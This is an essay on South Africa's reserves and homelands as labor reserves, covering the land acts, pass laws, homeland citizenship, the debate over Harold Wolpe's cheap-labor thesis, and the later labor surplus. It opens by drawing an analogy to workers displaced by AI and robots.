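# South Africa's Homelands as Labor Reserves, and What Happens to People When an Economy No Longer Needs Their Work

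## The reserves, the homelands and the question they raise about AI

For most of the twentieth century, South Africa restricted African landholding to a small part of the country, first in reserves and later in ten ethnic territories called homelands. White-owned mines, farms and factories drew much of their workforce from these areas. From the 1970s employers needed fewer of these workers, but the territories and the people in them remained. This history raises the general question of what happens to a population that a state keeps on separate land as a source of workers, once the economy stops needing them.

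The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. AI systems may take over most planning, design and office work while robots are still too clumsy or too expensive for much physical work. During that period, an economy run largely by AI would still need people to do physical work. If robots then became good enough to replace them, those people would be in a position somewhat like that of the homelands' residents in the 1970s and 1980s.

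A reserve was land that the laws of 1913 and 1936 set aside for African occupation. From the 1950s on, the apartheid government turned the reserves into ten territories that it called "homelands" and its critics called "bantustans". Migrant labor was contract work away from home, while the worker's family stayed in the reserve or homeland. Influx control was the system of pass laws and permits that determined which Africans could live and work in towns. The titles of the statutes vary because South African law called Africans "natives", then "Bantu" and later "Blacks".

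### The land laws and the 13 percent ceiling

The reserves were older than the laws that fixed them. *The Black Homelands of South Africa* (Butler, Rotberg and Adams, 1978) traces them to the nineteenth-century frontier, where settlers, Africans and the British government contended for land. The reserves were first meant to protect militarily weaker groups. Settler governments later also used them to keep administration cheap and to house the families of migrant workers. The protection was never firm, and in 1897 the Cape Colony opened Tswana land to white settlement, partly as punishment for a rebellion. The Cape had already tied reserved land to wage work through the Glen Grey Act of 1894, which capped the size of holdings. According to *'Natives' Land Act, 1913*, by Whites Writing Whiteness, a research project at the University of Edinburgh, the intention was that people for whom there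 was too little land would take paid work while still belonging to a "native place".

The Natives Land Act of 1913 applied territorial segregation to the whole country, three years after four British colonies had joined to form the Union of South Africa. According to Politicsweb's text of the *1913 Natives Land Act*, Africans could not buy or rent land outside the "scheduled native areas" from anyone who was not African unless the Governor-General approved. Non-Africans faced the same restriction inside those areas. The Act counted payment in cash or a share of the crop as rent, but not payment in labor, so an African family could go on living on a white-owned farm if it paid the owner in work. To count as a farm laborer, a man had to give at least ninety days' service a year and pay no rent.

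Accounts differ on how much this changed at once. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated apartheid-era abuses, wrote that the Act destroyed a thriving class of African landowners and peasant farmers "at a stroke". Evans (2025), in *Apartheid and the Bantustans*, a survey of the historical research, finds that the Act hastened evictions in the Orange Free State but had limited immediate effect elsewhere, and that sharecropping went on for decades. The wording of the Act supports Evans. One clause let existing tenancies continue until Parliament legislated again, and another withheld that protection from the Orange Free State. The writer Sol Plaatje documented what evicted families went through. He described a farmer named Kgobadi, who had been making £100 a year from his crops. The landowner offered him £18 a year for the labor of Kgobadi, his wife and his oxen,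 and told him to leave when he refused.

The scheduled areas made up about 7.4 percent of the country, according to the entry *Land Act* in the Dictionary of South African English. The Native Trust and Land Act of 1936 allowed a state trust to buy and hold a further 7.25 million morgen (roughly 6.2 million hectares). Published figures for the resulting total range from 12.5 percent of the country in the dictionary to 13.6 percent in the TRC's list of apartheid laws, and 13 percent is the usual round number. The government treated this total as a ceiling and would not consider adding more land when overcrowding worsened in the 1950s. By 1970, Africans were about 70 percent of the population. A companion law of 1936 removed African voters from the common roll in the Cape, the only province where more than a few Africans could vote. It instead offered Africans a handful of white representatives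 in Parliament and an advisory Natives Representative Council.

### Influx control

The government needed African workers in the towns, and it pushed men toward wage work with taxes they had to pay in cash. According to South African History Online, a public history project, young men left home to work for a period, sent or carried money back, and then returned to their families. By the 1930s, farming had collapsed in much of the reserves, and many households depended on this money. The arrangement also helped employers keep wages low.

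The Urban Areas Act of 1923 was the state's main tool for limiting how many Africans settled permanently in towns. Governments relaxed the controls during the Second World War, when factories were short of workers. In 1948 the National Party, the party of Afrikaner nationalism, narrowly won an election on the slogan of "apartheid", or separateness, and promised to enforce the controls again. White farmers, who were losing workers to manufacturing, supported this most strongly. Officials issued African men with a reference book, which its holders called the *dompas*, or "stupid pass", and later forced women to carry one too. Officials could "endorse out" anyone without the right stamps, which meant ordering them to leave town for a reserve.

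Section 10 of the urban areas legislation limited the system by allowing some Africans to live in towns permanently, and many in the National Party resented the government's failure to repeal it. Other Africans routinely faced the threat of arrest. While the pass laws were still in force, Cultural Survival, an advocacy group for Indigenous peoples, reported that there had been 12 million pass-law arrests since 1948 and that pass offenders made up a third of the country's prisoners. Parliament repealed the laws in 1986.

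### From reserves to homelands

The National Party had no plan for separate African states when it took office. Its first step was the Bantu Authorities Act of 1951, which abolished the Natives Representative Council and set up a hierarchy of tribal, regional and territorial authorities in the reserves. Chiefs ran these bodies and answered to the white government, which could dismiss them. Evans reports that Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister responsible and later prime minister, neither foresaw nor wanted ethnic self-government at that point. In 1955 a government commission under F. R. Tomlinson recommended heavy investment in farming and industry to make the reserves viable. Verwoerd refused to pay for industry on that scale.

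In 1959 Britain announced self-government for its three neighboring territories, now Lesotho, Botswana and Eswatini. The South African government hurriedly responded with the Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act, which sorted Africans into eight "national units" by language and culture, each with its own territory, and ended their remaining representation in Parliament. The government could now describe white rule as a form of decolonization. Transkei, the largest unbroken block of reserve land, received a constitution and a legislative assembly in 1963, with unelected chiefs in the majority. Most of the other territories got assemblies in 1971 and 1972.

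Eight units became ten through bargaining and accident. Kaiser Matanzima, the leader of Transkei, wanted a single territory for all Xhosa speakers, but the government would not take the profitable dairy farms that white owners held in the corridor between Transkei and Ciskei, so the two Xhosa homelands remained separate. KwaNdebele was established only after evictions from white farms, the persecution of non-Tswana people in Bophuthatswana and a campaign by Ndebele leaders had created a demand for it. Butler and colleagues note that as late as 1968 the minister in charge set conditions for independence so strict that meeting them would have taken at least a generation, but Transkei became "independent" in 1976.

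Evans concludes that the policy grew without an overall plan, in a "blundering and piecemeal manner." This matters for AI because it means that a series of measures adopted for other purposes can shut a population out of an economy. In 1913 policymakers wanted to regulate tenants, and in 1948 they wanted to hold workers on farms. The outcome was still not an accident, because by the 1960s officials were deliberately removing people to the homelands on a large scale.

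### The map and the people on it

The areas and percentages in the table come from Butler and colleagues, whose population figures date from 1970. The percentages show what share of the people the government assigned to each homeland actually lived there. The last column gives the year each of four homelands accepted what Pretoria called independence.

| Homeland | People assigned to it | Area, mid-1970s (square miles) | Share living there, 1970 | "Independence" |
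|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkei | Xhosa | 14,178 | 55% (with Ciskei) | 1976 |
| Ciskei | Xhosa | 3,547 | counted with Transkei | 1981 |
| Bophuthatswana | Tswana | 14,494 | 35% | 1977 |
| Venda | Venda | 2,333 | 67% | 1979 |
| KwaZulu | Zulu | 12,141 | 51% | none |
| Lebowa | Pedi, Northern Ndebele | 8,549 | 53% | none |
| Gazankulu | Shangaan, Tsonga | 2,576 | 32% | none |
| KaNgwane | Swazi | 818 | 16% | none |
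| Qwaqwa | Southern Sotho | 144 | 2% | none |
| KwaNdebele | Southern Ndebele | not yet settled | no figure | none |

Several homelands were made up of separate pieces of land. A consolidation plan of the 1970s would still have left KwaZulu in ten pieces and Bophuthatswana in six. Qwaqwa was a single small enclave to which the government had assigned about 1.45 million people. If they had all moved there, it would have had about 10,000 people per square mile. In 1970, 42 percent of Africans lived in their "own" homeland, 4 percent lived in someone else's, and 54 percent lived in the areas that the government called white. Butler and colleagues calculated that nearly 9 million people, white and Black, would have had to move for everyone to live in the area the government assigned to their group.

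The government did move a great many people. Simkins (1981), in *The economic implications of African resettlement*, estimated that the homelands' population grew from about 4.7 million in 1960 to 11.3 million in 1980, or about 4.5 percent a year. Evans links the increase mainly to new rural settlements, many of which the state laid out for people it removed from towns and white farms. Qwaqwa, the extreme case, grew from 24,000 people in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982.

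According to Simkins's figures, reported in Murray's *Ethnic nationalism and structural unemployment*, 43.3 percent of African women but only 35.6 percent of African men lived in the homelands in 1960. This gap fits a system in which men left to work and their families stayed behind. Murray also concludes from the figures that the state could not reverse the movement of people out of the homelands in absolute terms, but did raise the share of the African population living there over the two decades.

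### Citizenship, "independence" and the end of the homelands

More than half of all Africans lived outside the homelands, so the government turned to citizenship, which it could reassign without moving anyone. The *Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970*, published in the Government Gazette, made every African in the country a citizen of some homeland. A person could qualify by being born or living there, speaking a language its population used, being related to someone who lived there, or sharing a "cultural or racial background" with them. Many people became citizens of places they had never seen. Anyone who objected could appeal to the minister, whose decision was final.

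Under this law, a homeland citizen remained "for all purposes a citizen of the Republic", although accounts of apartheid, including the TRC's, often date the loss of South African citizenship to it. People lost their citizenship later, when Parliament declared each territory independent: Transkei on 26 October 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. In the June 1976 debate on Transkei, an opposition speaker in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1976) objected that the white minority meant to go on dominating most of the country "by getting rid of large numbers of people" who were its citizens. On the 1970 figures, the peoples assigned to these four homelands numbered about 6 million, or 40 percent of all Africans.

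The Supreme Court of South Africa's *Tshwete v Minister of Home Affairs* (1987) shows what the change could mean for one person. Stephen Tshwete was a South African citizen by birth and lived near East London, outside Ciskei. When Ciskei became independent on 4 December 1981, he became a citizen of Ciskei and a foreigner in South Africa without having moved. At first, a general exemption meant that Ciskeians did not need visas or residence permits. In November 1984 the Department of Home Affairs withdrew Tshwete's exemption by letter, and from then on, in the department's view, he needed a permit to live in his own home. The judges rejected the argument that people in his position had lost only the right to vote.

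Ministers intended this to apply eventually to all Black South Africans. Connie Mulder, who took over the department responsible for the homelands in 1978, predicted that eventually no Black person would qualify to live permanently in a town under section 10, "because they will all be aliens". The plan fell well short. Six of the ten homelands never took independence, and no state except South Africa recognized the four that did.

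The policy ended with white rule, after years of revolt and negotiation. The *Restoration and Extension of South African Citizenship Act* (1993), on Polity, gave South African citizenship back to citizens of the four territories from 1 January 1994. All ten homelands became part of a single South Africa again that April, when the country held its first election open to every adult.

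## How the reserves kept wages low

African families in the reserves lived partly on wages and partly on what they grew. In *Capitalism and Cheap Labour-Power in South Africa* (1972), Harold Wolpe, a South African academic working in Britain, argued that employers could therefore pay a man less than it cost to support his family. The article started a debate that continues among historians and anthropologists. *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology* (White 2025) counts more than two thousand citations of the article. *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa* (Beinart and Dubow 1995) reprints a shortened version with several of the replies.

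Liberal historians had mostly treated segregation as a product of racial prejudice that held the economy back, and many expected growth to wear it away. Wolpe, Martin Legassick and other Marxist scholars argued that employers had profited from segregation. Their view seemed to fit the 1960s, when the economy grew quickly while the government tightened its controls. *Contradiction and Uneven Development in South Africa* (2008) reports that between 1950 and 1979 the country's output grew about three and a half times in real terms, while average African wages stayed below the poverty datum line, a minimal measure of what a household needs. But growth and low wages can occur together for many reasons, so Wolpe had to show how the reserves brought wages down.

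### A wage for one person

The cost of reproduction is what it takes to keep a worker alive and fit, raise children, and support the old and the sick. In most industrial towns wages have to cover nearly all of this, because workers' families have little else to live on. A migrant's family had a plot in the reserve. Wolpe argued that an employer could therefore pay the man only what he needed for himself, while his relatives grew some of their own food. The relatives also brought up the children, nursed the sick, and looked after men between contracts and in old age, which spared employers and the state much of the cost of pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefits. The reserve subsidy is the part of the cost of reproduction that this farming and family care covered.

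The Chamber of Mines, which represented the gold-mining companies, said much the same to a government wage commission in 1944. It wanted workers to go home after each contract. Otherwise, it warned, "the subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear" and the worker would tend to settle permanently on the Witwatersrand, the gold-mining area around Johannesburg, "with increased requirements". It added that the mines could pay unskilled men less than other industries did only while this arrangement lasted. The companies were defending the low wages they paid, so they had a reason to exaggerate how much food the workers' families could grow. Still, their statement shows that they knew about the subsidy and wanted to keep it.

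Suppose a family needs 100 a year and its plot yields 40. A wage of 60 is then enough, and the employer saves 40 compared with one whose workers have no land. If the yield falls to 10, the same wage leaves the family with 70, which is 30 short. The employer could raise the wage to 90 and lose most of the saving. The family could move to town, where it would need the full 100 from wages, and probably more once it paid rent. Or the state could keep the family on its land and the wage at 60, leaving the family to live on 70. Wolpe believed that apartheid did the last of these.

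A family that grows part of its food can get by on a lower wage, but it can also hold out longer for a better offer. Wolpe therefore argued that harvests had to be large enough to feed the family for part of the year, but small enough that men still had to leave for work. The mining companies also avoided competing with each other for workers. Ashman, in *Racial capitalism and South Africa's changing race-class articulations*, describes how they recruited jointly through the Chamber of Mines, so that men could not move to a mine that paid more. If the mines had bid against each other, workers might have kept some of the subsidy.

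### Why the subsidy shrank

The arrangement depended on relatives supporting one another and on most families keeping some land. Wolpe thought the government helped with both. It recognized much of African customary law and gave powers to chiefs, which helped hold extended families together. One rule limited each man in the reserves to one plot, which made it hard for richer Africans to buy out their neighbors. The Land Act of 1913 also closed the reserves to white buyers. Wolpe argued that historians had overlooked how this ban helped employers by keeping migrants' families from losing the land that supplemented their wages. He called the ban's effects "possibly unintended", and his defenders have relied on that phrase ever since.

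Migration and land shortage gradually ruined the farming that the arrangement depended on. The reserves had fixed boundaries and a growing population, many of the strongest workers were away at any given time, and the state spent very little on agriculture there. One official estimated that before 1929 a Transkei family of five earned about £4 a year from selling the produce left over after meeting its own needs. As harvests shrank, more people left for the towns. The urban share of the African population rose from 12.6 percent in 1911 to 23.7 percent in 1946. Many of the newcomers took factory jobs, settled and raised families, and eventually had no useful connection to a plot in the reserves.

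These families needed a full wage, and workers fought for one. By Wolpe's figures, employers lost about 1.7 million working hours to strikes by African workers in the 1940s, ten times as many as in the 1930s. The largest was the African mineworkers' strike of 1946. After 1948 the new government outlawed strikes by African workers and refused to recognize their unions. It used the pass laws and a network of labor bureaus to send workers where employers wanted them. In the homelands it relied on chiefs to keep order cheaply. Wolpe concluded that the state was now using force to keep wages low, where it had once relied on harvests from the reserves.

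Wolpe also disagreed with Legassick on this point. Legassick had described apartheid as the gold mines' labor system extended to factories, with the reserves serving the same purpose as before. Wolpe replied that they could not, because many families there no longer grew enough food to make much difference. He considered the similarity between segregation and apartheid misleading because, although both produced cheap labor, families bore more of the burden under apartheid by going without.

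### What happened to the harvests

Wolpe supported this account with reports by government commissions, which had complained of falling harvests and eroded soil since the early 1930s. His statistics were weaker evidence. Simkins quotes the series Wolpe relied on in *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969*. It shows maize output in the reserves falling from 3.7 million bags in 1934 to 1.2 million in 1936, then recovering to 3.0 million in 1939. Because the 1936 harvest was one of the worst on record in the reserves and output then mostly recovered, these six years of figures cannot establish a long decline.

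Simkins tested the claim with agricultural censuses going back to 1918. Moll (1988) summarizes and disputes Simkins's 1981 results in *No Blade of Grass*, a study of farming in Transkei. Simkins found that the reserves could not feed their own population even in 1918, that production held up, precariously, for about three decades, and that output per head fell sharply only after 1948. This matters for Wolpe's argument because a collapse after 1948 could have shaped what the National Party did later, but could not have brought it to power that year.

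Moll puts the turning point in the early 1930s. He objects that Simkins measured total harvests and harvests per person but not yields per unit of land. During these years the state was adding land to the reserves, families were plowing steep and stony ground they had previously left alone, and migrants were spending their pay on more cattle. Producing the same amount therefore took more and more land and money. Simkins also made too little allowance for the condition of the animals. The table gives figures Moll collected for Transkei, the largest reserve.

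| Transkei | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in number of cattle | +8.8% (1920–1930) | −0.6% (1930–1950) |
| Share of cattle that died each year | 4.9% (1920s) | 9.2% (1936–1951) |
| Weight of cattle | often about 600 lb (1920s) | about 400 lb (1950s) |
| Maize per hectare, in 90-kg bags | 2.1 to 3 (1939–1942) | 2.5 (1972) |

Thin oxen could not plow deeply, and after a dry winter they were sometimes too weak to plow until December, which reduced the next harvest. White farmers also suffered from drought and erosion, but they had plenty of land, cheap workers and large state subsidies. Their maize yields rose from about 7 bags per hectare in the 1950s to about 20 by 1972. A former chief agricultural officer told Moll about a man of around forty in western Transkei in the late 1940s who had bought a cow with his wages every year for fifteen years. All his cattle but one heifer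 had died and his land had washed away, so he took his family to Cape Town to look for work.

Officials probably undercounted what families grew. Lipton (1976) points out that people ate much of their maize green, before anyone measured the dry harvest. The anthropologist Monica Hunter had described Xhosa families living this way for nearly four months of the year. Moll reports that Lipton would raise the Tomlinson Commission's estimate for the early 1950s from 2.4 bags per hectare to about 4.2. This correction means that farming met more of a family's needs than the official figures suggest. The evidence of decline still holds, because families had presumably eaten green maize in earlier years too.

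The reserves had also become unequal, which averages don't show. By the 1940s at least a third of Transkei households had no land, about half had few animals or none, and only about a tenth had enough stock to live mainly by farming. The Tomlinson Commission found that 12.7 percent of families received 46.3 percent of the income earned inside the reserves. Wages set on the assumption that a worker's family had a harvest at home were too low from the start for workers whose families had no land.

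Around 1941, according to a government commission whose figures Moll uses, migrants' earnings covered about two thirds of what an average Transkei family consumed. That is close to the 60/40 split in the illustration above, although the commission made generous assumptions about harvests. By the 1970s, farming depended on wages at least as much as the reverse. White describes research in Lesotho and Transkei by the anthropologists Colin Murray and Andrew Spiegel, who found that the households with the best access to wages also had the most crops and livestock. These households used wages to buy animals and work their fields. White notes that this does not refute Wolpe, who had already dated the decline of reserve farming to the decades before 1950.

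### Why the state refused the Tomlinson plan

The government could have tried to restore the subsidy by investing in the reserves. The Tomlinson Commission, which it appointed in 1950, proposed spending £104 million on them over ten years. The plan would have ended the rule of one plot per man so that some families could farm full-time on larger holdings. Everyone else would have given up farming and taken jobs in new industries that white-owned companies would build inside the reserves and along their borders.

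Wolpe suggested two probable reasons for the government's refusal, which he inferred from the plan's consequences rather than from cabinet records. The plan would have created a large landless class, many of whom would have moved to the towns and needed full wages. It would also have created a class of prosperous African farmers, who could have competed with white farmers and become a political threat. In the example above, neither group would have supplied workers at 60, because the farmers would have grown 100 and needed no wage, while the landless would have grown nothing and needed a wage of 100.

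The plan also offered little to those who wanted the races to live apart. The commission estimated that even if the government adopted all its recommendations, there would still be as many Africans as white people in the "white" areas by the end of the century. Wolpe, writing in 1972, already thought this far too optimistic. Evans adds that no amount of technical improvement could have made up for the unequal division of land, which the commission left in place. Verwoerd's refusal to pay for industry on this scale is easy to explain, since the cost was high and the benefits would have gone mainly to people who could not vote.

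The state intervened in reserve farming through what officials called "betterment", dividing land into separate areas for houses, crops and grazing and moving scattered households into villages. According to Moll, officials at first hoped residents would cooperate, but they never did, and after 1954 the state reorganized land on a large scale by force. The state also preserved people's rights to plots and grazing, even where those rights were worth almost nothing. Moll thinks this served a political purpose, because a man with a claim to land could still see himself as a farmer who had fallen on hard times and would one day stop migrating, and was less likely to join other workers in demanding a place in town.

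### Factories on the homeland borders

From 1960 the government encouraged white-owned companies to build factories just outside the homelands, so that workers could live in the homelands and work across the border. Wolpe's figures for 1960 to 1968 show about £160 million invested in these areas and about 100,000 jobs for Africans. By 1969 border industries were taking on 30 percent of the Africans who entered employment each year.

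The government exempted the companies from the wage rules and industrial agreements that applied elsewhere. They could therefore hire Africans for skilled jobs that the law or union agreements kept for white workers in the cities, and pay them much less. African unions had no legal recognition there either. Officials and employers also assumed that people in the homelands needed less to live on than people in Johannesburg. A 1961 five-year plan for developing the reserves set aside £57 million, two thirds of it for laying out towns and only £7.3 million for soil conservation. Wolpe expected these towns to become "rural village slums".

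He saw the factories as a substitute for migration. Workers went home every evening instead of once a year, but they still had no right to live in a city, and the homeland authorities were still responsible for their children and for them in old age. The lack of legal protection and the low standard of living around them kept their wages down, while farming played little part.

The factories provided few jobs compared with the number of people who needed work. Wolpe counted 100,000 jobs, or about 12,500 a year. Simkins estimates in his paper on resettlement that the homelands' population grew by about 330,000 a year between 1960 and 1980. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of these people were children and others already had jobs as migrants. Even so, factories on this scale could replace only part of the migration from the homelands. Later governments also allowed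 white investors inside the homelands and offered them tax holidays and cheap loans.

### Who wanted the reserves?

Some Marxist historians went further than Wolpe and argued that mining companies had lobbied for the 1913 Act to secure cheap migrant labor. Later research has not supported them. Evans reports that Harvey Feinberg, in a 1993 study of the Act's passage, found no evidence of a mining lobby but found that farmers from the Orange Free State had influenced the Act. Evans also mentions the influence of British humanitarians.

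Beinart and Delius (2014), in *The Historical Context and Legacy of the Natives Land Act of 1913*, find that the Act did not directly take land from Africans and most immediately weakened the position of Black tenants on white-owned farms. This fits the view that farmers had the most to gain, but farmers were divided too. South African History Online's *Intervention from Above* reports that many small farmers depended on income from sharecroppers and did not want them removed, and that the state did not enforce the law.

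Farmers and mining companies also competed for the same workers. The 1936 land law strengthened labor tenancy because farmers wanted protection from mines and factories that could pay more. Evans concludes that farmers' unions contributed more than mining companies to the tightening of influx control after the war. Ashman, who defends the view that apartheid rested on cheap labor, describes these laws as compromises that divided African workers between mines and farms. That is plausible, but it implies that the mining companies did not design the system on their own.

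The mines also found many of their workers outside South Africa, up to half between 1910 and 1940 by Wolpe's estimate. From the 1920s and 1930s the gold mines relied increasingly on men from Mozambique, Malawi and other countries, partly to avoid competing with South African employers. If they could hire so many people abroad, they had less need of the 1913 Act than the theory of a mining lobby assumes. But foreign recruitment also supports Wolpe's argument about wages, because men from Mozambique too left families at home who grew food and looked after children. The mines could therefore benefit from the same kind of subsidy without any South African law reserving the land.

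Historians of African societies have raised a different objection, which Beinart and Dubow summarize. Before colonial governments had taken control of their territory, some chiefs sent young men to work and used the earnings to buy guns to defend their independence. Later, many communities tried to make sure migrants came back, and migrants wanted to keep their claim to land. Belinda Bozzoli adds that large-scale migration was possible only because African men had enough authority over women to keep them at home in charge of farms and families. Beinart and Dubow think she underestimates what the women themselves wanted, since rural women also joined protests to defend their land and way of life.

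These findings help to explain why the reserves lasted. Africans who had lost most of their land defended what remained, and some of their political leaders accepted the principle of reserves because they feared losing even more. The arrangement was still unfair, and taxes and land shortage had left most families little choice about sending someone to work.

### Why apartheid and not reform?

The decline of reserve farming left employers and politicians with more than one option. *Rethinking the 'race-class debate' in South African historiography* (Posel, 1983) uses Wolpe's own historical account to make this point. The United Party, which governed until 1948, favored limited reforms. Many urban manufacturers supported it because they wanted settled, better-trained workers and could afford to pay them more. The National Party wanted stricter control, which suited farmers who needed cheap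 unskilled labor and white workers who feared competition. Employers could have made money under either policy.

Posel concludes that the crisis in the reserves may have been necessary for apartheid but was not enough to cause it. She calls Wolpe's explanation functionalist, meaning that it explains a policy by its useful effects for some group. Such an explanation cannot explain why voters and politicians chose one useful policy over another. Part of the reason is that the National Party won the election, largely on the votes of white farmers in the Transvaal. In the illustration, the United Party would have let some families move to town and earn closer to 100, and its defeat depended as much on who could vote as on the harvest.

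She also objects that Wolpe and Legassick paid too little attention to how racial policy worked against employers. Overcrowding in the reserves drove people into the towns that influx control was meant to keep them out of. Manufacturers needed skilled workers and customers with money, and migrant labor gave them too few of either. In later work, which Beinart and Dubow discuss, Posel found that officials tried to separate Africans who already had rights in the towns from those who did not, and that they never fully controlled movement between town and country. Apartheid was therefore more than an extension of the mines' labor system to the rest of the population.

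### What survives of Wolpe's argument

Wolpe's defenders can point out that he described what the 1913 Act did for employers and left open whether anyone had intended it, so he never attributed the Act to a mining lobby. Feinberg's research is therefore a strong objection to historians who believed that the mining companies were behind the Act, but a weak one to Wolpe's account of wages. But if the effects were unintended, the subsidy explains only why employers wanted to keep the reserves, as the Chamber of Mines plainly did in 1944, and not why the state created them.

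Wolpe revised his position in 1988. Ashman quotes his later view that the relationship between capitalism and white rule was "simultaneously functional and contradictory", and that which side was stronger depended on historical conditions. She thinks the original argument still holds for mining and farming. She grants that the liberals were partly right about manufacturing, because factories came to depend on a settled, skilled African workforce that the law prohibited. That workforce later organized the strikes of 1973.

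White gives the most sympathetic of the recent reassessments. He thinks Wolpe was wrong to treat South Africa as an exception, because employers everywhere rely on unpaid work, mostly by women, that feeds and raises the people they hire. Including this work also helps with the problem of the failed harvests. Grandmothers can go on raising children after the fields stop producing, so the subsidy from care could continue after the subsidy from crops had almost disappeared. Wolpe mentioned family care but concentrated on crops, and his critics mostly argued about crops too. The illustration likewise gives a figure for the maize but none for the care.

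The best-supported part of the thesis is that farming and family care in the reserves allowed employers, especially the mines, to pay migrants less than a family needed, at least until the 1930s. The claim that collapsing harvests led to apartheid is weaker, because the dates are disputed and Posel has shown that another policy was available. The weakest claim is that the mines designed the reserves. Wolpe's argument does not depend on it, and later research contradicts it.

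His account of apartheid also assumed that employers still wanted the workers. He described the border factories and the labor bureaus as ways of producing and directing a cheap workforce, which was reasonable in 1972, after a decade of fast economic growth. But low wages save employers money only when they have jobs to offer. The homelands no longer subsidized anyone's wage bill by housing people whom no one wanted to hire, and those people's relatives had to support them out of whatever pay and pensions still came in.

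## When workers in the homelands stopped being needed

White farmers and mining companies complained of labor shortages for much of the twentieth century. By 1982, according to Greenberg's *State Against the Market in South Africa*, the mines' recruiting offices in Transkei had put up security fences to keep job seekers from breaking in. The shortage had become a surplus in less than ten years. Throughout this time, the state ran an elaborate system for sending workers from the homelands to the employers who asked for them.

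### How an employer got a worker

A 1952 law set up a national network of labor bureaus. A man who lived in a homeland could not legally go to Johannesburg and look for a job. He had to register as a work seeker at the bureau in his own district, often a small office run by the tribal authority, and wait. An employer in town who wanted to hire a migrant applied to the town's bureau. According to Hindson's *The Role of the Labour Bureaux in South Africa*, the labor officer's permission depended on whether there was a job, whether a suitable local person could fill it, and whether the migrant would have suitable housing.

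Officials then sent the request, known as a requisition, to a homeland district, where a clerk filled it from the people waiting. The recruit agreed to a contract, officials registered it, and he left without his family. When the contract ended he had to go home. Some men could return to the same employer each year under a "call-in card", which renewed the contract automatically. The others went back to the queue. Hindson quotes an African witness who had described this treatment of workers to a government commission in the early 1930s: "We are just so many horses that have to be stabled".

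Africans with section 10 rights escaped this cycle because they could live in town permanently. A person qualified if they had lived in a town continuously since birth, worked there for one employer for ten years, or lived there lawfully for fifteen. A man's wife, unmarried daughters and younger sons could qualify through him. Any other African needed a permit to stay longer than 72 hours, and anyone prosecuted for staying without one had to prove in court their right to be there.

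Officials also influenced which kinds of employer could recruit in which district. Lacey calls this zoning in *Feudalism in the age of computers*, a 1984 article based on interviews in the homelands. A labor officer in Transkei told an interviewer that requisitions for workers were scarce, so his office gave none to the districts where the mines recruited, to "give all districts a fair chance". Men in those districts could then get only mine contracts. Officials also informally closed some remote areas to every employer except farmers. At Sada, a settlement in Ciskei, one man still had the words "farm labour only" in his reference book ten years after the state had moved him there.

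Zoning helped employers because people with no other offers will accept low pay. Itsoseng, a settlement of between 30,000 and 50,000 people in Bophuthatswana, could supply workers only to farms and small towns in the western Transvaal. More than half of its workforce had no job, and the already low wages in those towns fell further.

### How far did officials control the market?

Greenberg once described the labor bureau law as "a veritable Berlin Wall" between country and town. He changed his mind, partly because of interviews he did with labor officials and mine recruiters in four homelands in April 1982. Courts heard some 4.5 million influx control cases during the 1970s, which shows how much force the state used, but also how many people ignored the rules. In 1967 a government committee complained that "picky and workshy" Africans were living in the cities for months or years without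 permission and turning down the jobs officials offered them.

Employers ignored the rules too. Hindson reports that many hired a worker first and had the bureau stamp the contract afterward, and that large numbers never registered their workers. Posel (1990), in *The State and Policy-Making in Apartheid's Second Phase*, reports that by the end of the 1950s officials were already complaining that they had very little control over the urban labor market. Employers were bringing in more and more migrants even though unemployment was growing in the towns.

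People kept coming to the cities illegally, despite the arrests, because they could earn much more there than at home. Greenberg cites a calculation for Lebowa, where incomes were very low. Someone who left to work illegally in Johannesburg and spent three months of the year in jail for it would still earn 255 percent more than by staying at home. Even with nine months in jail, the gain was 85 percent. The calculation assumes that a person without papers could find a job in the city, which became harder as unemployment rose.

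Simkins estimated that without the controls, the urban population in 1980 would have been 2.7 million higher. Hindson finds that the bureaus nearly always put influx control ahead of finding people work. The system was therefore much better at sending unemployed people to the homelands than at matching them with employers, which mattered more as jobs grew scarce.

### The economics of a labor surplus

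*Labour Supply in the South African Economy* (Knight, 1977) describes two paths for a country where some people work for wages and the rest live mainly by small-scale farming. On the first path, employers add more jobs each year than there are new workers. People leave the land until employers run short of workers and have to raise wages, train their workers and let them settle. On the second path, there are fewer new jobs than new workers. The extra people have to stay on the land, where they add little or nothing to the harvest, so average income falls and people become willing to work for less. If unions or the government keep wages up anyway, the gap between people with jobs and people without them widens.

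Economists often assume that growth moves a country from the second path to the first, but Knight thought South Africa might have gone the other way. In the 1960s, African employment outside farming grew by 3.8 percent a year, faster than the African labor force. But the labor force was about twice as large as the number of these jobs, so it still grew by more people each year. Around 1970, growth of 3.8 percent on nearly 3 million jobs added about 113,000 jobs a year, while the labor force grew by about 175,000 people.

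To estimate the surplus, Knight took the African labor force, subtracted everyone with a job outside homeland farming, and then subtracted the number of full-time farmers the homelands could support. The estimates for 1970 ranged from 378,000 to 1.6 million people, or 7 to 28 percent of the African labor force. The range is wide because the data were poor. Two surveys of white farms taken around the same time differed by 278,000 in their counts of regular male workers. But Knight estimated the surplus under eight sets of assumptions, and it had risen since 1951 under all of them.

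Few of these people would have called themselves unemployed, because much of the surplus took the form of longer waits between contracts. In the early 1950s the average migrant in industry and services spent about 26 months in a "white" area and then six months at home. Knight calculated that by 1970, if the men of the rural homelands had shared the available work equally, each would have spent nearly ten months at home for every twelve months away. They did not share it equally, so some men waited much longer. In a 1960s survey of two districts in Transkei and two in Ciskei, people who had no land and had not worked for at least four months made up 22.5 percent of the labor force in the Transkei districts and 9.6 percent in the Ciskei districts.

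### Machines on the farms

White farmers owned 48,000 tractors in 1950 and 210,000 in 1969. According to Knight, the tractors did not reduce the number of farm jobs at first, because they replaced oxen and let farmers plant more land, which took more people to harvest. As late as 1969, farmers told their union they were short of 105,000 African men. Part of the reason was that they paid less than any other large employer, and the pass laws kept their workers from leaving for better jobs.

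The number of African workers on white farms then fell by about 170,000, or one in five. Greenberg reports 678,500 regular and 169,500 casual workers in the late 1960s, and 565,000 regular and 112,000 casual workers in 1979. Over the same period the state was helping white farmers combine their land into larger farms and was evicting tenants and their families.

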